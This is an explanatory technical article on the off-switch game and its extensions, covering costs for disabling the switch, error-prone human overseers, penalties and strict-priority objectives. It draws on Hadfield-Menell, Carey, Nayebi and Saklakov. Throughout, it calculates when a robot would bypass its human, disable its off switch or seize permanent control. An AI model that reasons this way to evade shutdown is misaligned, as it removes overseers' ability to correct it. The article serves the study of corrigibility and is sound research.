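# The off-switch game with added costs, extra actions or a second human

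## The basic off-switch game and what it leaves out

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that can prevent a person from turning it off. It has two players, a robot and a human, and lasts a single round. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues devised it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to work out when a machine that pursues a goal would have reason to leave its off switch alone. The peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title in the 2017 proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and several later papers build on this work.

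The worry behind the model is much older. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing raised the possibility of keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because a machine that is off achieves nothing. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." "The Off-Switch Game" was meant to put the argument in a form that allows calculation. It also dropped the assumption, made in most artificial intelligence research until then, that the machine knows its objective exactly.

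### Two players and three moves

The robot has one action in mind. Carrying it out would bring the human some utility U, a number that is positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. The human knows U. She cannot write her preferences down correctly and hand them over, however, so the robot has only a belief about U, in the form of a probability distribution. The robot moves first and has three choices:

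- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it. Disabling the switch is one way to do this, and the model treats every other way of bypassing her as the same move.
- It can defer, which means that it announces the action and waits. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off. The original paper writes this move as w(a).
- It can switch itself off.

The outcome in which the robot is off has utility 0, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than nothing happening.

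| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's decision matters only in the top row. Both players receive the payoff shown in each entry, which game theorists call a common payoff. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, whatever that turns out to be, and has no interests of its own. If a robot in this model disables its switch, it is because it expects the human to be better off that way.

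Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published paper.) Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A robot with only these two options would act, and it would do serious harm one time in five.

### Why a robot would let a rational human decide

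Write π for the probability that the human allows the action when the robot asks. It may depend on U, and for a sensible human it will. Deferring then has the expected value E[πU], where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. The robot compares this with the better of its two other moves, and the difference is its incentive to defer:

Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0)

When Δ is positive, the robot strictly prefers to defer. When Δ is negative, the robot acts at once if E[U] is positive and switches itself off if E[U] is negative. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), which is mainly about games with several robots, defines a robot as corrigible when Δ is at least zero. More broadly, the word means willing to accept correction or shutdown.

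Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of two differences, so one can also write

Δ = min( E[−(1 − π)U], E[πU] )

The left-hand term is the advantage of deferring over acting at once. The two moves differ only when the human presses the switch, which happens with probability 1 − π, and the robot then forgoes U. The right-hand term is the advantage of deferring over switching off.

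If the human is rational, in the narrow sense that she allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it otherwise, the left-hand term becomes the expected harm she prevents and the right-hand term becomes the expected good she lets through. Neither term can be negative, so Δ can't be either. The first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues includes this result and a stricter one. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both terms are above zero and deferring is the uniquely best move.

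In the example, a rational human allows the action in the 80 per cent of cases where it is worth +10 and stops it in the rest. Deferring is worth 8 and acting is worth 4, so Δ = 4, which is the expected harm averted (0.2 × 20). The result holds however confident the robot is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its action still gains a little by deferring, because the human will catch the mistake in the remaining one per cent of cases.

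The theorem is closely related to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can use it well. The human's decision gives the robot information about the sign of U, which is why the model needs a human whose choice depends on U. If she instead allows the action with a fixed probability p, whatever it is worth, deferring has the value p × E[U]. This lies between the value of acting and the value of switching off, so it never exceeds the larger of the two, and the robot has no reason to preserve the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read earlier work on the shutdown problem, by Nate Soares and others in 2015, as essentially this case, where the best achievable result is a robot that is indifferent to its switch.

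Uncertainty on the robot's side is just as necessary once the human can err. Suppose the robot is sure that U has some particular value u. If u is positive, Δ = −(1 − π)u; if u is negative, Δ = πu. Neither expression can rise above zero, and each reaches zero only when the human is certain to make the right choice. A robot that is sure of its goal therefore gains nothing by asking, and it loses something whenever there is a chance of a wrong answer. (The preprint appears to print the two cases of this formula, its Equation 4, the wrong way round. As printed, Δ would never be negative, which contradicts the corollary that the formula is meant to prove. The signs here follow from the definition of Δ.)

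### Humans who make mistakes

Real people are not rational in the sense of the theorem, and it is not obvious that a robot should always defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, which is to drive safely to the school, and the child cannot judge whether something has gone wrong, so disabling the switch looks like the right decision. The theory has to account for such cases without allowing every robot to treat its owner as incapable of judging.

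The simplest way to bring mistakes in is a fixed error rate ε, the probability that the human makes the wrong decision when the robot asks. She then stops a good action with probability ε and allows a bad one with the same probability. In the running example deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

and acting at once is still worth 4. The robot defers as long as ε is at most 1/3.

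| Error rate ε | Value of deferring | Δ | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 2.8 | Defer |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 | Indifferent between deferring and acting |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | Act at once |

At an error rate of ε = 0.5, the human's decisions are no better than a coin toss, and deferring to her is worth half as much as acting. The robot stops deferring once ε exceeds 4/12, or about 0.33. This break-even rate is the expected harm from acting divided by the sum of the expected harm and the expected good.

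That ratio also applies to the case of the toddler. With the stakes still at +10 and −20, a robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good tolerates a human error rate of just under 10 per cent. At 99 per cent it tolerates about 2 per cent, and few human supervisors of anything complicated are that reliable. The reasoning that justifies the car in bypassing the toddler would therefore also lead an overconfident robot to bypass a competent adult, because Δ depends on the robot's beliefs about U and the human, whether or not those beliefs are true.

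A human with a fixed error rate is a special case of the model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017). The paper shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if good, its average utility if bad, and the human's probability of deciding correctly in each case. (The formula for deferring in the main theorem has a wrong index; the last line of the proof has it right.) In the running example, if a lax human allows every good action but misses half of the bad ones, deferring is worth 8 − 2 = 6. If an overcautious human stops every bad action but also half of the good ones, deferring is worth only 4, the same as bypassing her. Needless vetoes reduce the value of deferring more because this robot starts out thinking that its action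 is probably fine.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the 2017 model by Wängberg and colleagues treats an erring human as someone who minimises her own utility, which they find counterintuitive. It is counterintuitive as psychology, but the human has only two possible replies, so any mistake means choosing the worse one, and the objection does not change the arithmetic. A fixed error rate has a different weakness, since it makes a person as likely to approve a catastrophic action as to misjudge a trivial one.

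Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had avoided this with what they call a noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little depends on the decision. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable she is. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit she turns into a coin toss. With β = 10 she allows an action worth +10 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth −20 about 12 per cent of the time, while for an action worth +1 she is close to guessing. Deferring to her in the running example is worth about 5.4, so the robot still asks.

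### How much uncertainty is enough

For the noisily rational human the original paper concentrates on beliefs that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Its second theorem splits the incentive to defer into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The term before it is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly she responds to U. If she were on average more likely to allow worse actions, E[π′] would be negative and no amount of uncertainty would make deferring worthwhile.

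The formula still leaves averages to compute, and for some years there was no simple rule in print for where the robot's choice tips over. Agrawal and colleagues supplied one in 2026. With a normal belief and a noisily rational human, deferring is at least as good as both alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

The proof starts with a positive mean μ, for which Δ is the average of −U / (e^(U/β) + 1) over the belief. One factor of this expression combines with the bell curve and shifts its centre from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). The remaining factor takes opposite values at U and −U, so it averages to zero over a bell curve centred on zero. Δ is therefore zero when μ equals σ²/(2β), negative when μ is larger and positive when it is smaller. The result for a negative mean follows because a belief and its mirror image give the same Δ, although one robot would act without asking where the other would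 switch itself off.

Doubling the standard deviation σ quadruples the range of means at which the robot defers, whereas doubling β halves it. The rule does not strictly apply to the running example, which has only two possible values of U, but a robot with a normal belief of the same mean (4) and variance (144) would defer up to β = 18. Solving the two-valued case directly gives a limit of about 18.9, at which point the human wrongly stops the good action 37 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 26 per cent of the time. The normal distribution is therefore a good approximation here, but it may not be for a belief with a small chance of disaster far out in one tail.

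The threshold σ²/(2β) is specific to the noisily rational human's pattern of error, but the robot's need for some uncertainty is more general. Benavoli and colleagues rebuild the game with a robot that learns what the human wants from her stated preferences. In their example, the human compares pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot fits a statistical model of her taste to the answers. It can then adopt a new recipe, leave the decision to her or do nothing. The human has trouble telling apart options of similar value and chooses almost at random between them. They arrive at the same necessary condition, that a robot will refrain from disabling its switch only if it is uncertain about her utility. Their version also addresses another of their criticisms of the 2017 model, that its robot never learns about the human's preferences.

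Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue against making robots as uncertain as possible, since a robot with no idea what people want cannot tell which action to propose. They simulated a robot built for a population of customers, each of whom gives it a noisy indication of her preferences. The average benefit to customers peaked when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Additional uncertainty further strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and this loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

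### Four complications

The basic game is deliberately simple: it lasts one round, and the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this second feature an important limitation, because a robot that could learn about U in some other way might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Just after describing the three moves, "The Off-Switch Game" lists in one sentence four ways to make the model more complex: impose a cost on the robot for disabling the switch, give the robot more options, make the human's information about the robot's plans uncertain, or add a second human. It leaves how these would interact with the robot's incentives as "an important question for future work".

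Each complication changes a different part of the game. A cost for disabling the switch lowers the robot's payoff from acting at once, which is the E[U] inside the maximum in the definition of Δ, but doesn't change the human's decision. If the robot has more options, deferring has to beat more alternatives, and the robot must also choose which action to propose to the human.

In the basic game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth to her when she decides, and the theorem about rational humans depends on this. If she is uncertain about the robot's plans, π depends on what she observes rather than on U itself, and even a perfectly rational human may allow a harmful action or stop a good one. The definition of Δ contains one π and one U, so adding a second human makes it unclear whose decision π represents and whose utility U represents.

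## What a cost for disabling the switch does to the robot's choice

Disabling an off switch may have a cost for the robot, such as the time and energy needed to defeat a lock or a penalty its designers wrote into its objective. Let c be this cost, in the same units as U, and suppose the robot incurs it whenever it acts without giving the human a chance to stop it. Acting at once is then worth E[U] − c instead of E[U], while deferring is still worth E[πU] and switching off is still worth 0. The robot chooses in the same way whether c is a real loss to somebody or only a number in its objective, though the difference matters a good deal to the human.

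No published paper appears to analyse the off-switch game with a cost for disabling the switch as the only change. Two papers discussed below add such a cost, but they also change other parts of the game. In other recent work, Benavoli and colleagues discuss a cost for sending the robot information about the human's preferences, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes costs for asking the human and for her oversight. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contains the off-switch game as a special case, but there the machine's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned rather than uncertainty about what the human wants. Unless a source is named, the formulas and figures below are therefore new calculations from the original definitions.

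With the cost included, the incentive to defer is

Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U] − c, 0)

and the same step as in the basic game turns this into

Δ = min( c − E[(1 − π)U], E[πU] )

The cost c appears only in the left-hand term, which compares deferring with acting at once. That term also contains E[(1 − π)U], the net loss the robot expects from shutdowns. This loss is the value of the good actions the human stops, minus the harm she prevents by stopping bad ones. The robot prefers deferring to acting when the net loss is smaller than c.

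### When the human is rational

A rational human never stops a good action, so the net loss from shutdowns is zero or negative, and acting is never better than deferring, even without a cost. Adding c can at most strengthen the robot's existing preference. In the running example (+10 with probability 0.8, −20 with probability 0.2), deferring to the human is worth 8 and acting is worth 4 − c, so Δ rises from 4 to 4 + c. It stops rising at 8 because the robot would then rather switch itself off than act, and c doesn't affect the value of being off.

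If the robot is sure that its action is good, deferring and acting are worth the same in the basic game, so the game doesn't determine which the robot will choose. Any positive cost c breaks the tie in favour of deferring.

A small penalty of this kind also matters in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which studies a system that learns what a human values but has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function. The system must obey a shutdown instruction if it receives one, but it can take a detour that prevents the human from giving the instruction. Its designers try to remove the incentive to do this by giving it, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. If the detour slightly reduces its reward, the system doesn't take it, and the human can achieve an average result of 0.9. If the detour slightly increases its reward, a faulty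 system always takes it. One time in twenty this leads to a loss of 50, and no strategy gives the human a positive average result.

Carey considers the gain as realistic as the cost, since a system might find another use for the hardware of its shutdown button. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, encounters a similar difficulty with agents that are supposed to accept changes to their goals. The method removes an agent's reason to incur a cost to prevent an update. But an action that prevents updates at no cost is still no worse than its alternatives, so Hudson recommends that disrupting the update channel be "at least minimally costly".

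A negative c means that the robot gains from disabling the switch. An uncertain robot can still leave the switch alone if the gain is small enough. In the running example with a rational human, the robot disables its switch only if the gain exceeds 4, which is the expected harm that the human would prevent. A robot that is indifferent when c is zero would disable its switch for any gain.

### When the human makes mistakes

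Once the human can err, the cost can change what the robot does. With an error rate of ε, deferring in the running example is worth 8 − 12ε and acting is worth 4 − c. Deferring is at least as good as acting when

ε ≤ (4 + c) / 12

Each unit of cost therefore adds about 8 percentage points to the error rate the robot will tolerate, until c reaches 4.

| Cost c | Value of acting | Highest ε at which the robot defers | Robot's move above that rate |
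|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.33 | Act at once |
| 1 | 3 | 0.42 | Act at once |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Act at once |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | Act at once |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 | Indifferent between acting and switching off |
| More than 4 | Negative | 0.67 | Switch itself off |

At ε = 0.5, the human's answer is a coin toss and deferring is worth 2. Deferring is the better move only if disabling the switch costs more than 2.

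The five numbers that Wängberg and colleagues use to describe the game give the same comparison for any belief and any pattern of human error. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its average benefit if good, and H the average size of the harm if bad. Let r₁ be the probability that the human correctly allows a good action and r₂ the probability that she correctly stops a bad one. The robot disables the switch only if

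p(1 − r₁)G − (1 − p)r₂H > c

The first term is the expected loss from wrongful shutdowns, and the second is the expected loss that rightful shutdowns avoid. The robot must also expect the action to be worth more than c, since otherwise it would rather be off. With c = 0, the condition above is the test that Wängberg and colleagues state as a corollary, except that the printed version seems to contain an error. Both terms in the printed version are zero or negative, so a robot using it would never act without asking, however poor the human's judgement. Subtracting the value of deferring, as given in the last line of their main proof, from the value of acting gives the condition above.

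The condition treats missed bad actions and wrongful shutdowns separately, whereas a single error rate combines them. The lax human described earlier misses half of the bad actions but causes no wrongful shutdowns, so the robot defers to her even when disabling the switch has no cost. The overcautious human stops half of the good actions. She causes an expected loss of 4 and avoids an expected loss of 4, so any cost above zero is enough to make the robot defer to her. The coin-tossing human makes both kinds of mistake half the time. She also causes an expected loss of 4 but avoids only 2, so deference to her requires a cost of 2.

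If E[U] is positive, a cost of E[U]/2 is enough to make the robot defer to a noisily rational human, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This holds whatever the shape of the robot's belief and however large β is. She stops a good action less than half the time and a bad one more than half the time, so the net loss from her shutdowns can't exceed the loss from deciding by coin toss, which is half of E[U]. In the running example, the sufficient cost is 2, and a cost of 1 raises the limit on β from about 18.9 to about 39.5.

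### What the cost leaves unchanged

Since c is missing from the right-hand term of Δ, it doesn't affect the choice between deferring and switching off. In the running example, deferring has a negative value once ε is above 2/3 (at ε = 0.7 it is worth −0.4), so no cost for disabling the switch can make the robot defer to a human who is wrong that often. Instead, the robot acts at once if the cost is below 4 and switches itself off if the cost is above 4. Designers who raised the cost step by step would see the robot go from bypassing the human to shutting itself down without ever deferring to her. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce such a high error rate, but the human could be wrong this often if somebody had misled her about what the action does.

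Raising the cost c also stops having any effect once c reaches E[U]. From then on, acting without asking is no better than being off, and Δ stays at E[πU]. In the running example, costs of 5 and 5 million lead to the same behaviour. If the robot expects its action to do more harm than good, so that E[U] is negative, it would not have acted without asking anyway, and the cost has no effect at any size.

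Designers would also have to penalise the robot for switching itself off to make it defer regardless of the human's error rate. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this in a version of the game where the human and the robot may have different information. The robot's objective has five parts, and the one with the greatest weight gives it +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting without her and −1 for switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on this part. Nayebi proves that the robot always waits, whatever information each player has, and notes that this holds for any rate of human error.

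In the notation used here, if d is the penalty for self-shutdown, then

Δ = min( c − E[(1 − π)U], d + E[πU] )

In the running example, a robot with c above 8 and d above 4 defers even to a human who is always wrong. Following her decisions is then worth −4 on average, which is worse than having no robot. Nayebi proves that being corrigible does not imply being beneficial, or the reverse. Guaranteeing a benefit requires additional assumptions, chiefly that the human presses the switch whenever she expects the action to turn out worse than shutdown. If only disabling the switch has a cost, the robot can still withdraw when it thinks the human's judgement is worse than useless.

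### Why the cost matters most to a confident robot

Uncertainty gives a robot little reason to defer when it is already fairly sure of its action. Take a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so that it sees a probability of about 2.3 per cent that the action is harmful. With a rational human and no cost, Δ is the expected harm that she prevents. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ this is

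σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. Here it comes to 0.0540 − 0.0455, or about 0.0085. A cost of only 0.1, which is 5 per cent of what the robot expects the action to be worth, raises Δ to about 0.1085, nearly thirteen times as much.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief (mean 2) | Δ without a cost | Δ with c = 0.1 |
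|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7912 | 0.8912 |
| 2 | 0.1666 | 0.2666 |
| 1 | 0.0085 | 0.1085 |
| 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.1000 |

The robot with a standard deviation of 4 hardly needs the cost to keep it from disabling its switch. The one with a standard deviation of 0.5 has almost no other reason to leave its switch alone, and a tiny benefit, like the one in Carey's example, would be enough to make it disable the switch.

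With a rational human, all of these robots defer, so the table measures how secure that choice is. The difference matters in practice when the human makes mistakes. Under Agrawal and colleagues' rule for a noisily rational human, the robot with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 defers only if β is at most 0.25. At that value, the human wrongly stops an action worth +2 about once in 3,000 times, and hardly any supervisor could be that accurate. With a cost of 0.1 for disabling the switch, the limit on β rises to about 0.71 (found numerically), and the human may then wrongly stop such an action nearly 6 per cent of the time.

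In the extreme case, the robot is certain that its action has some positive value u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in the basic game deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the human is rational. When disabling the switch has a cost c, deferring can be optimal even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. The net loss from shutdowns is (1 − π)u, so the robot defers as long as the probability of a wrongful shutdown is at most c/u. If u is 10 and c is 1, it accepts a veto up to one time in ten. The robot still expects to learn nothing from the human's decision and regards every shutdown as a mistake, but it defers because the expected loss from these mistakes is no greater than the cost of disabling the switch.

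Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that capable agents are generally in this situation when they treat their goals as settled and see no corrective value in human intervention. Such an agent has a reason to weaken the human veto, and whether it does so depends on how the cost of the veto compares with the cost of evading it. In the formula for the certain robot, these costs are (1 − π)u and c respectively. Clark describes the task of alignment work as keeping the veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade". Clark exempts agents that are genuinely uncertain about their objectives, for which the earlier results on the off-switch game still hold.

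A model by Denis Saklakov indicates how much a price has to achieve when nothing else restrains the machine. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that collects one unit of reward per step for as long as it runs. At each step humans shut it down for good with probability p. The agent can instead remove their control permanently, for a one-time cost C and the loss of one step's reward. It values each later step at γ times the one before, with γ below 1. Taking control is the better choice exactly when

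C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first fraction is the value of running without interference, and the second is the value of staying under human control. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per step, these are 99 and 50.25, so it takes a cost of at least 48.75 to deter the agent from disabling the switch. With γ = 0.9 and a risk of 10 per cent per step, the threshold is about 3.7.

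The patient agent's threshold is so high partly because the game is repeated, so incurring the cost once protects it from shutdown for ever. Saklakov's agent also cares only about its own reward, and the probability of shutdown doesn't depend on whether its work is good or bad. Every shutdown is therefore a pure loss to the agent, and the cost must exceed that whole loss to deter it from disabling the switch. A robot in the off-switch game subtracts from the loss the harm that the human prevents. If she is competent and the robot is uncertain enough, there may be no net loss for the cost to outweigh.

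A cost can make the robot defer when deferring is worse for the human. In the running example, with a coin-tossing human and a cost of 3, the robot defers and the result is worth 2 to her on average, while acting would have been worth 4, not counting the cost. If the robot's beliefs are accurate, a cost that changes its decision about whether to ask can only reduce the value it achieves, because without the cost it was already choosing the best of its three moves.

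The case for a cost is stronger when the robot may be overconfident. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that its action is worth +10 rather than −20, but such actions are good only 80 per cent of the time. The human errs in 10 per cent of cases. The robot calculates that deferring to her would lose 0.99 from good actions stopped and save 0.18 from harm prevented, a net loss of 0.81, so without a cost it bypasses her. The true average result is then 4. With any cost between 0.81 and 9.7, the value the robot expects from acting, it defers, and the true average result is 6.8. If the robot's confidence had been justified, the same cost would have left the human 0.81 worse off on average.

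The self-driving car with a toddler on board can be just as confident. If the child would respond to a switch at random, the car expects a net loss of 4.85 from letting the child decide. A cost for disabling the switch of between 0.81 and 4.85 therefore makes the car defer to the adult who errs 10 per cent of the time but still bypass the toddler. This works only if the car judges its passengers correctly, because if it mistakes the competent adult for someone who guesses, it expects the same net loss of 4.85 and bypasses her too.

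## Who bears the cost, and how large it should be

### Real costs and penalties

Suppose the off switch is behind a steel door, and the robot would use fuel and an hour of working time to cut through it. The fuel belongs to the human and she is waiting for the work, so this cost, c, lowers her utility as well as the robot's payoff. Acting at once is worth E[U] − c to both, and the game keeps its common payoff. The designers could instead write into the robot's objective that it loses c points whenever it bypasses her. This penalty uses up no resources, so acting at once is worth E[U] − c to the robot but still E[U] to the human. The game no longer has a common payoff, and the robot may choose a move that it expects to be worse for her.

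The robot makes the same choice in both cases, but the effects on the human differ, as the running example shows when she decides by coin toss (ε = 0.5). (As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.)

| Cost c | Robot's move | Human's average result if c is a real cost | Human's average result if c is a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Act at once | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Act at once | 3 | 4 |
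| 1.9 | Act at once | 2.1 | 4 |
| 3 | Defer | 2 | 2 |

The penalty does no harm if it is too small to change the robot's move, but above 2 it halves the human's average result. A real cost that is too small to deter the robot reduces the human's result by c every time. If the real cost exceeds 2, the robot is right to defer, because cutting through the door would leave the human with less than 2, but she would still have been better off without the door.

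If the robot's beliefs are accurate, a penalty of c makes the human lose at most c on average, because the penalty changes the robot's move only if the robot expects to give up less than c by not acting.

One advantage of a steel door over a penalty is that it also discourages a robot whose objective contains a mistake, because getting through the door uses fuel and time, which are useful for almost any goal. A penalty is itself part of the objective, and a programmer who gets its sign wrong turns it into a reward for disabling the switch. In the running example with a rational human, the robot disables its switch only for a gain of more than 4, so a penalty of 3 with the wrong sign would do no damage, but a penalty of 5 would make the robot bypass a human who never errs.

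### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The overconfident robot described earlier is one case where a penalty helps because the robot's beliefs are wrong. Carey shows how such mistakes can defeat the off-switch game's argument from uncertainty, starting with a version of the faulty system that has no switch. The system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. Because of the sign error, the faulty system calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54 and so always more than 1.

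This system is uncertain about what the human wants, in line with the off-switch game's recommendation, and treats her instructions as evidence about θ. But no evidence about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, the risky option actually yields −50. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. The most the human can gain in any case is 2, so no strategy gives her a positive average. Adding a switch that the system is free to ignore doesn't help, because pressing it only gives the system more evidence about θ.

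Carey traces the failure to an assumption behind the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's preferences from its evidence. A faulty prior belief can do the same damage as a faulty reward function, and a trial period may not reveal the fault. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot should obey orders for a while, check how well its model predicts them, and start using its own judgement only if the predictions are good. Carey imagines a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and treats them as a single action. Whenever the human chooses the good action, the robot sees her choose this single action, so it predicts her perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the bad version for ever.

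In the running example, suppose the robot believes that its action is good with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.3, and the human's error rate is 0.4. The robot values deferring at 3.2 and acting at 4, so without a penalty it acts, and the true average result is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. A penalty just above 0.8 for disabling the switch makes it defer. The human then stops 60 per cent of the bad actions and 40 per cent of the good ones, so the true average result is −3.8. Switching the robot off would give a better result, 0, but no such penalty can achieve that while the robot expects deferring to be worth 3.2.

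The penalty gains 7.2 if the robot has made this mistake and loses 0.8 if it has not, so it is worth having if the designers think the chance of the mistake is above 10 per cent. However, a robot that shared their doubts wouldn't need the penalty. At a 10 per cent chance of the mistake, it would put the probability of a good action at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Acting and deferring would then both be worth 2.5, and with any more doubt the robot would defer without a penalty.

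This is the main reply to Carey. A comment introducing the Alignment Forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes it in general terms. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game.) The commenter, who advised on the work, points out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. An assistant that asks only when it is uncertain also seems preferable to one that asks before every minor action, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

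The same comment concedes that Carey's criticism applies again once the robot has learned everything it can. If such a robot is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate won't change its mind, because it can attribute the request to a bias against admitting plain tastes. Carey also doubts that designers could make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter. That would take far too much computation, and the shortcuts the robot used instead would have to be free of bugs.

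If designers can describe a likely mistake and estimate its probability, they do better to build that uncertainty into the robot than to add a penalty, because the robot can then still bypass a toddler who tries to switch it off when it should. A penalty is more useful against mistakes that nobody has anticipated, but nobody can calculate how large it should be for those mistakes.

### The right size

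For a single decision, the ideal penalty is the amount by which the robot overestimates the net loss from shutdowns. With that penalty, the robot prefers acting to deferring exactly when acting is better for the human. In the last example, the robot expects shutdowns to lose 0.8 on balance, but they actually save 7.2. The ideal penalty is therefore 8, although any penalty above 0.8 has the same effect. For a car that correctly judges that a toddler can't supervise it, the ideal penalty is zero.

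Designers who knew the robot's error in every case could simply correct its beliefs. In practice, they have to pick one penalty for many decisions, and a penalty that is large enough when the stakes are low can be too small when they are high. If both payoffs in the example are 100 times larger (+1,000 and −2,000), the net loss that the robot expects from shutdowns rises from 0.8 to 80. A penalty of 1 would deter the robot in the original case but not in the larger one, where its mistake makes the human lose 720 instead of 7.2.

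Carey's own proposal needs only a tiny cost, but it also needs a small software module that would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The module would be simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and "some small incentive" to keep it, even if the system's beliefs or reward function are wrong.

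It is difficult to remove the larger incentive so that the small one determines the system's choice. Keeping the system exactly indifferent to shutdown at every moment often leaves its choice undefined. If it settles every tie by deferring to the human, it defers whenever its actions affect the chance of shutdown, which leaves it little autonomy. Carey leaves this problem open.

### Strict priority for the switch

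Nayebi deals with the problem of scale by tying the penalty to the largest possible stakes. In order of weight, the five scores that make up the robot's objective reward waiting for the human, leaving the switch as likely to work as before, making only true statements, preserving the ability to pursue a range of other goals, and doing the task. Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and suppose that the task can never be worth more than B or less than −B. Besides descending order, the theorem for a single round requires that

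α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c_min|

where |c_min| is a positive number no larger than 1 that belongs to the fourth score. Under these conditions every optimal robot waits for the human, preserves the switch, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. It pursues the task only within those limits.

In the running example B is 20, and in the most favourable case (|c_min| = 1) weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 would be enough. Bypassing the human moves the first score from +83 to −83, a loss of 166, while the robot could gain at most 165 from all the other scores together. Strict priority in this design is therefore a finite penalty just large enough for the assumed limit on the stakes, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designers set B too low.

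Nayebi justifies the separate scores with an impossibility result. No single reward function makes an agent corrigible in every environment where it can rewrite its own reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn, and where some catastrophes look mildly rewarding to it. Although the five scores also add up to one number, Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights keep the first four scores dominant. The 2026 version adds a term that penalises the robot for changing its own values.

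Carey's argument also applies here, because a robot that has to learn these scores from data may learn them wrongly. Nayebi answers with a bound on the probability that the robot acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has too much impact. This probability is at most C × (planning error + 4 × error in the objective), where C depends on the margin by which the weights meet the three conditions. With the weights above, C is about 2.3. Guaranteeing a probability below 1 per cent would require a combined error of less than about 0.004 points, on a scale where the first score alone spans 166. Larger weights widen the margin, but they also multiply any error in the scores they apply to.

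The theorem for several rounds requires a much stronger condition. The margins by which the weights meet the conditions must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value of the next round relative to the present one and S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Under the conditions as printed, the margin for the fourth score is less than α₄ and S is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore excludes any robot that gives much weight to future rounds, although such robots have the most to gain from disabling their switch.

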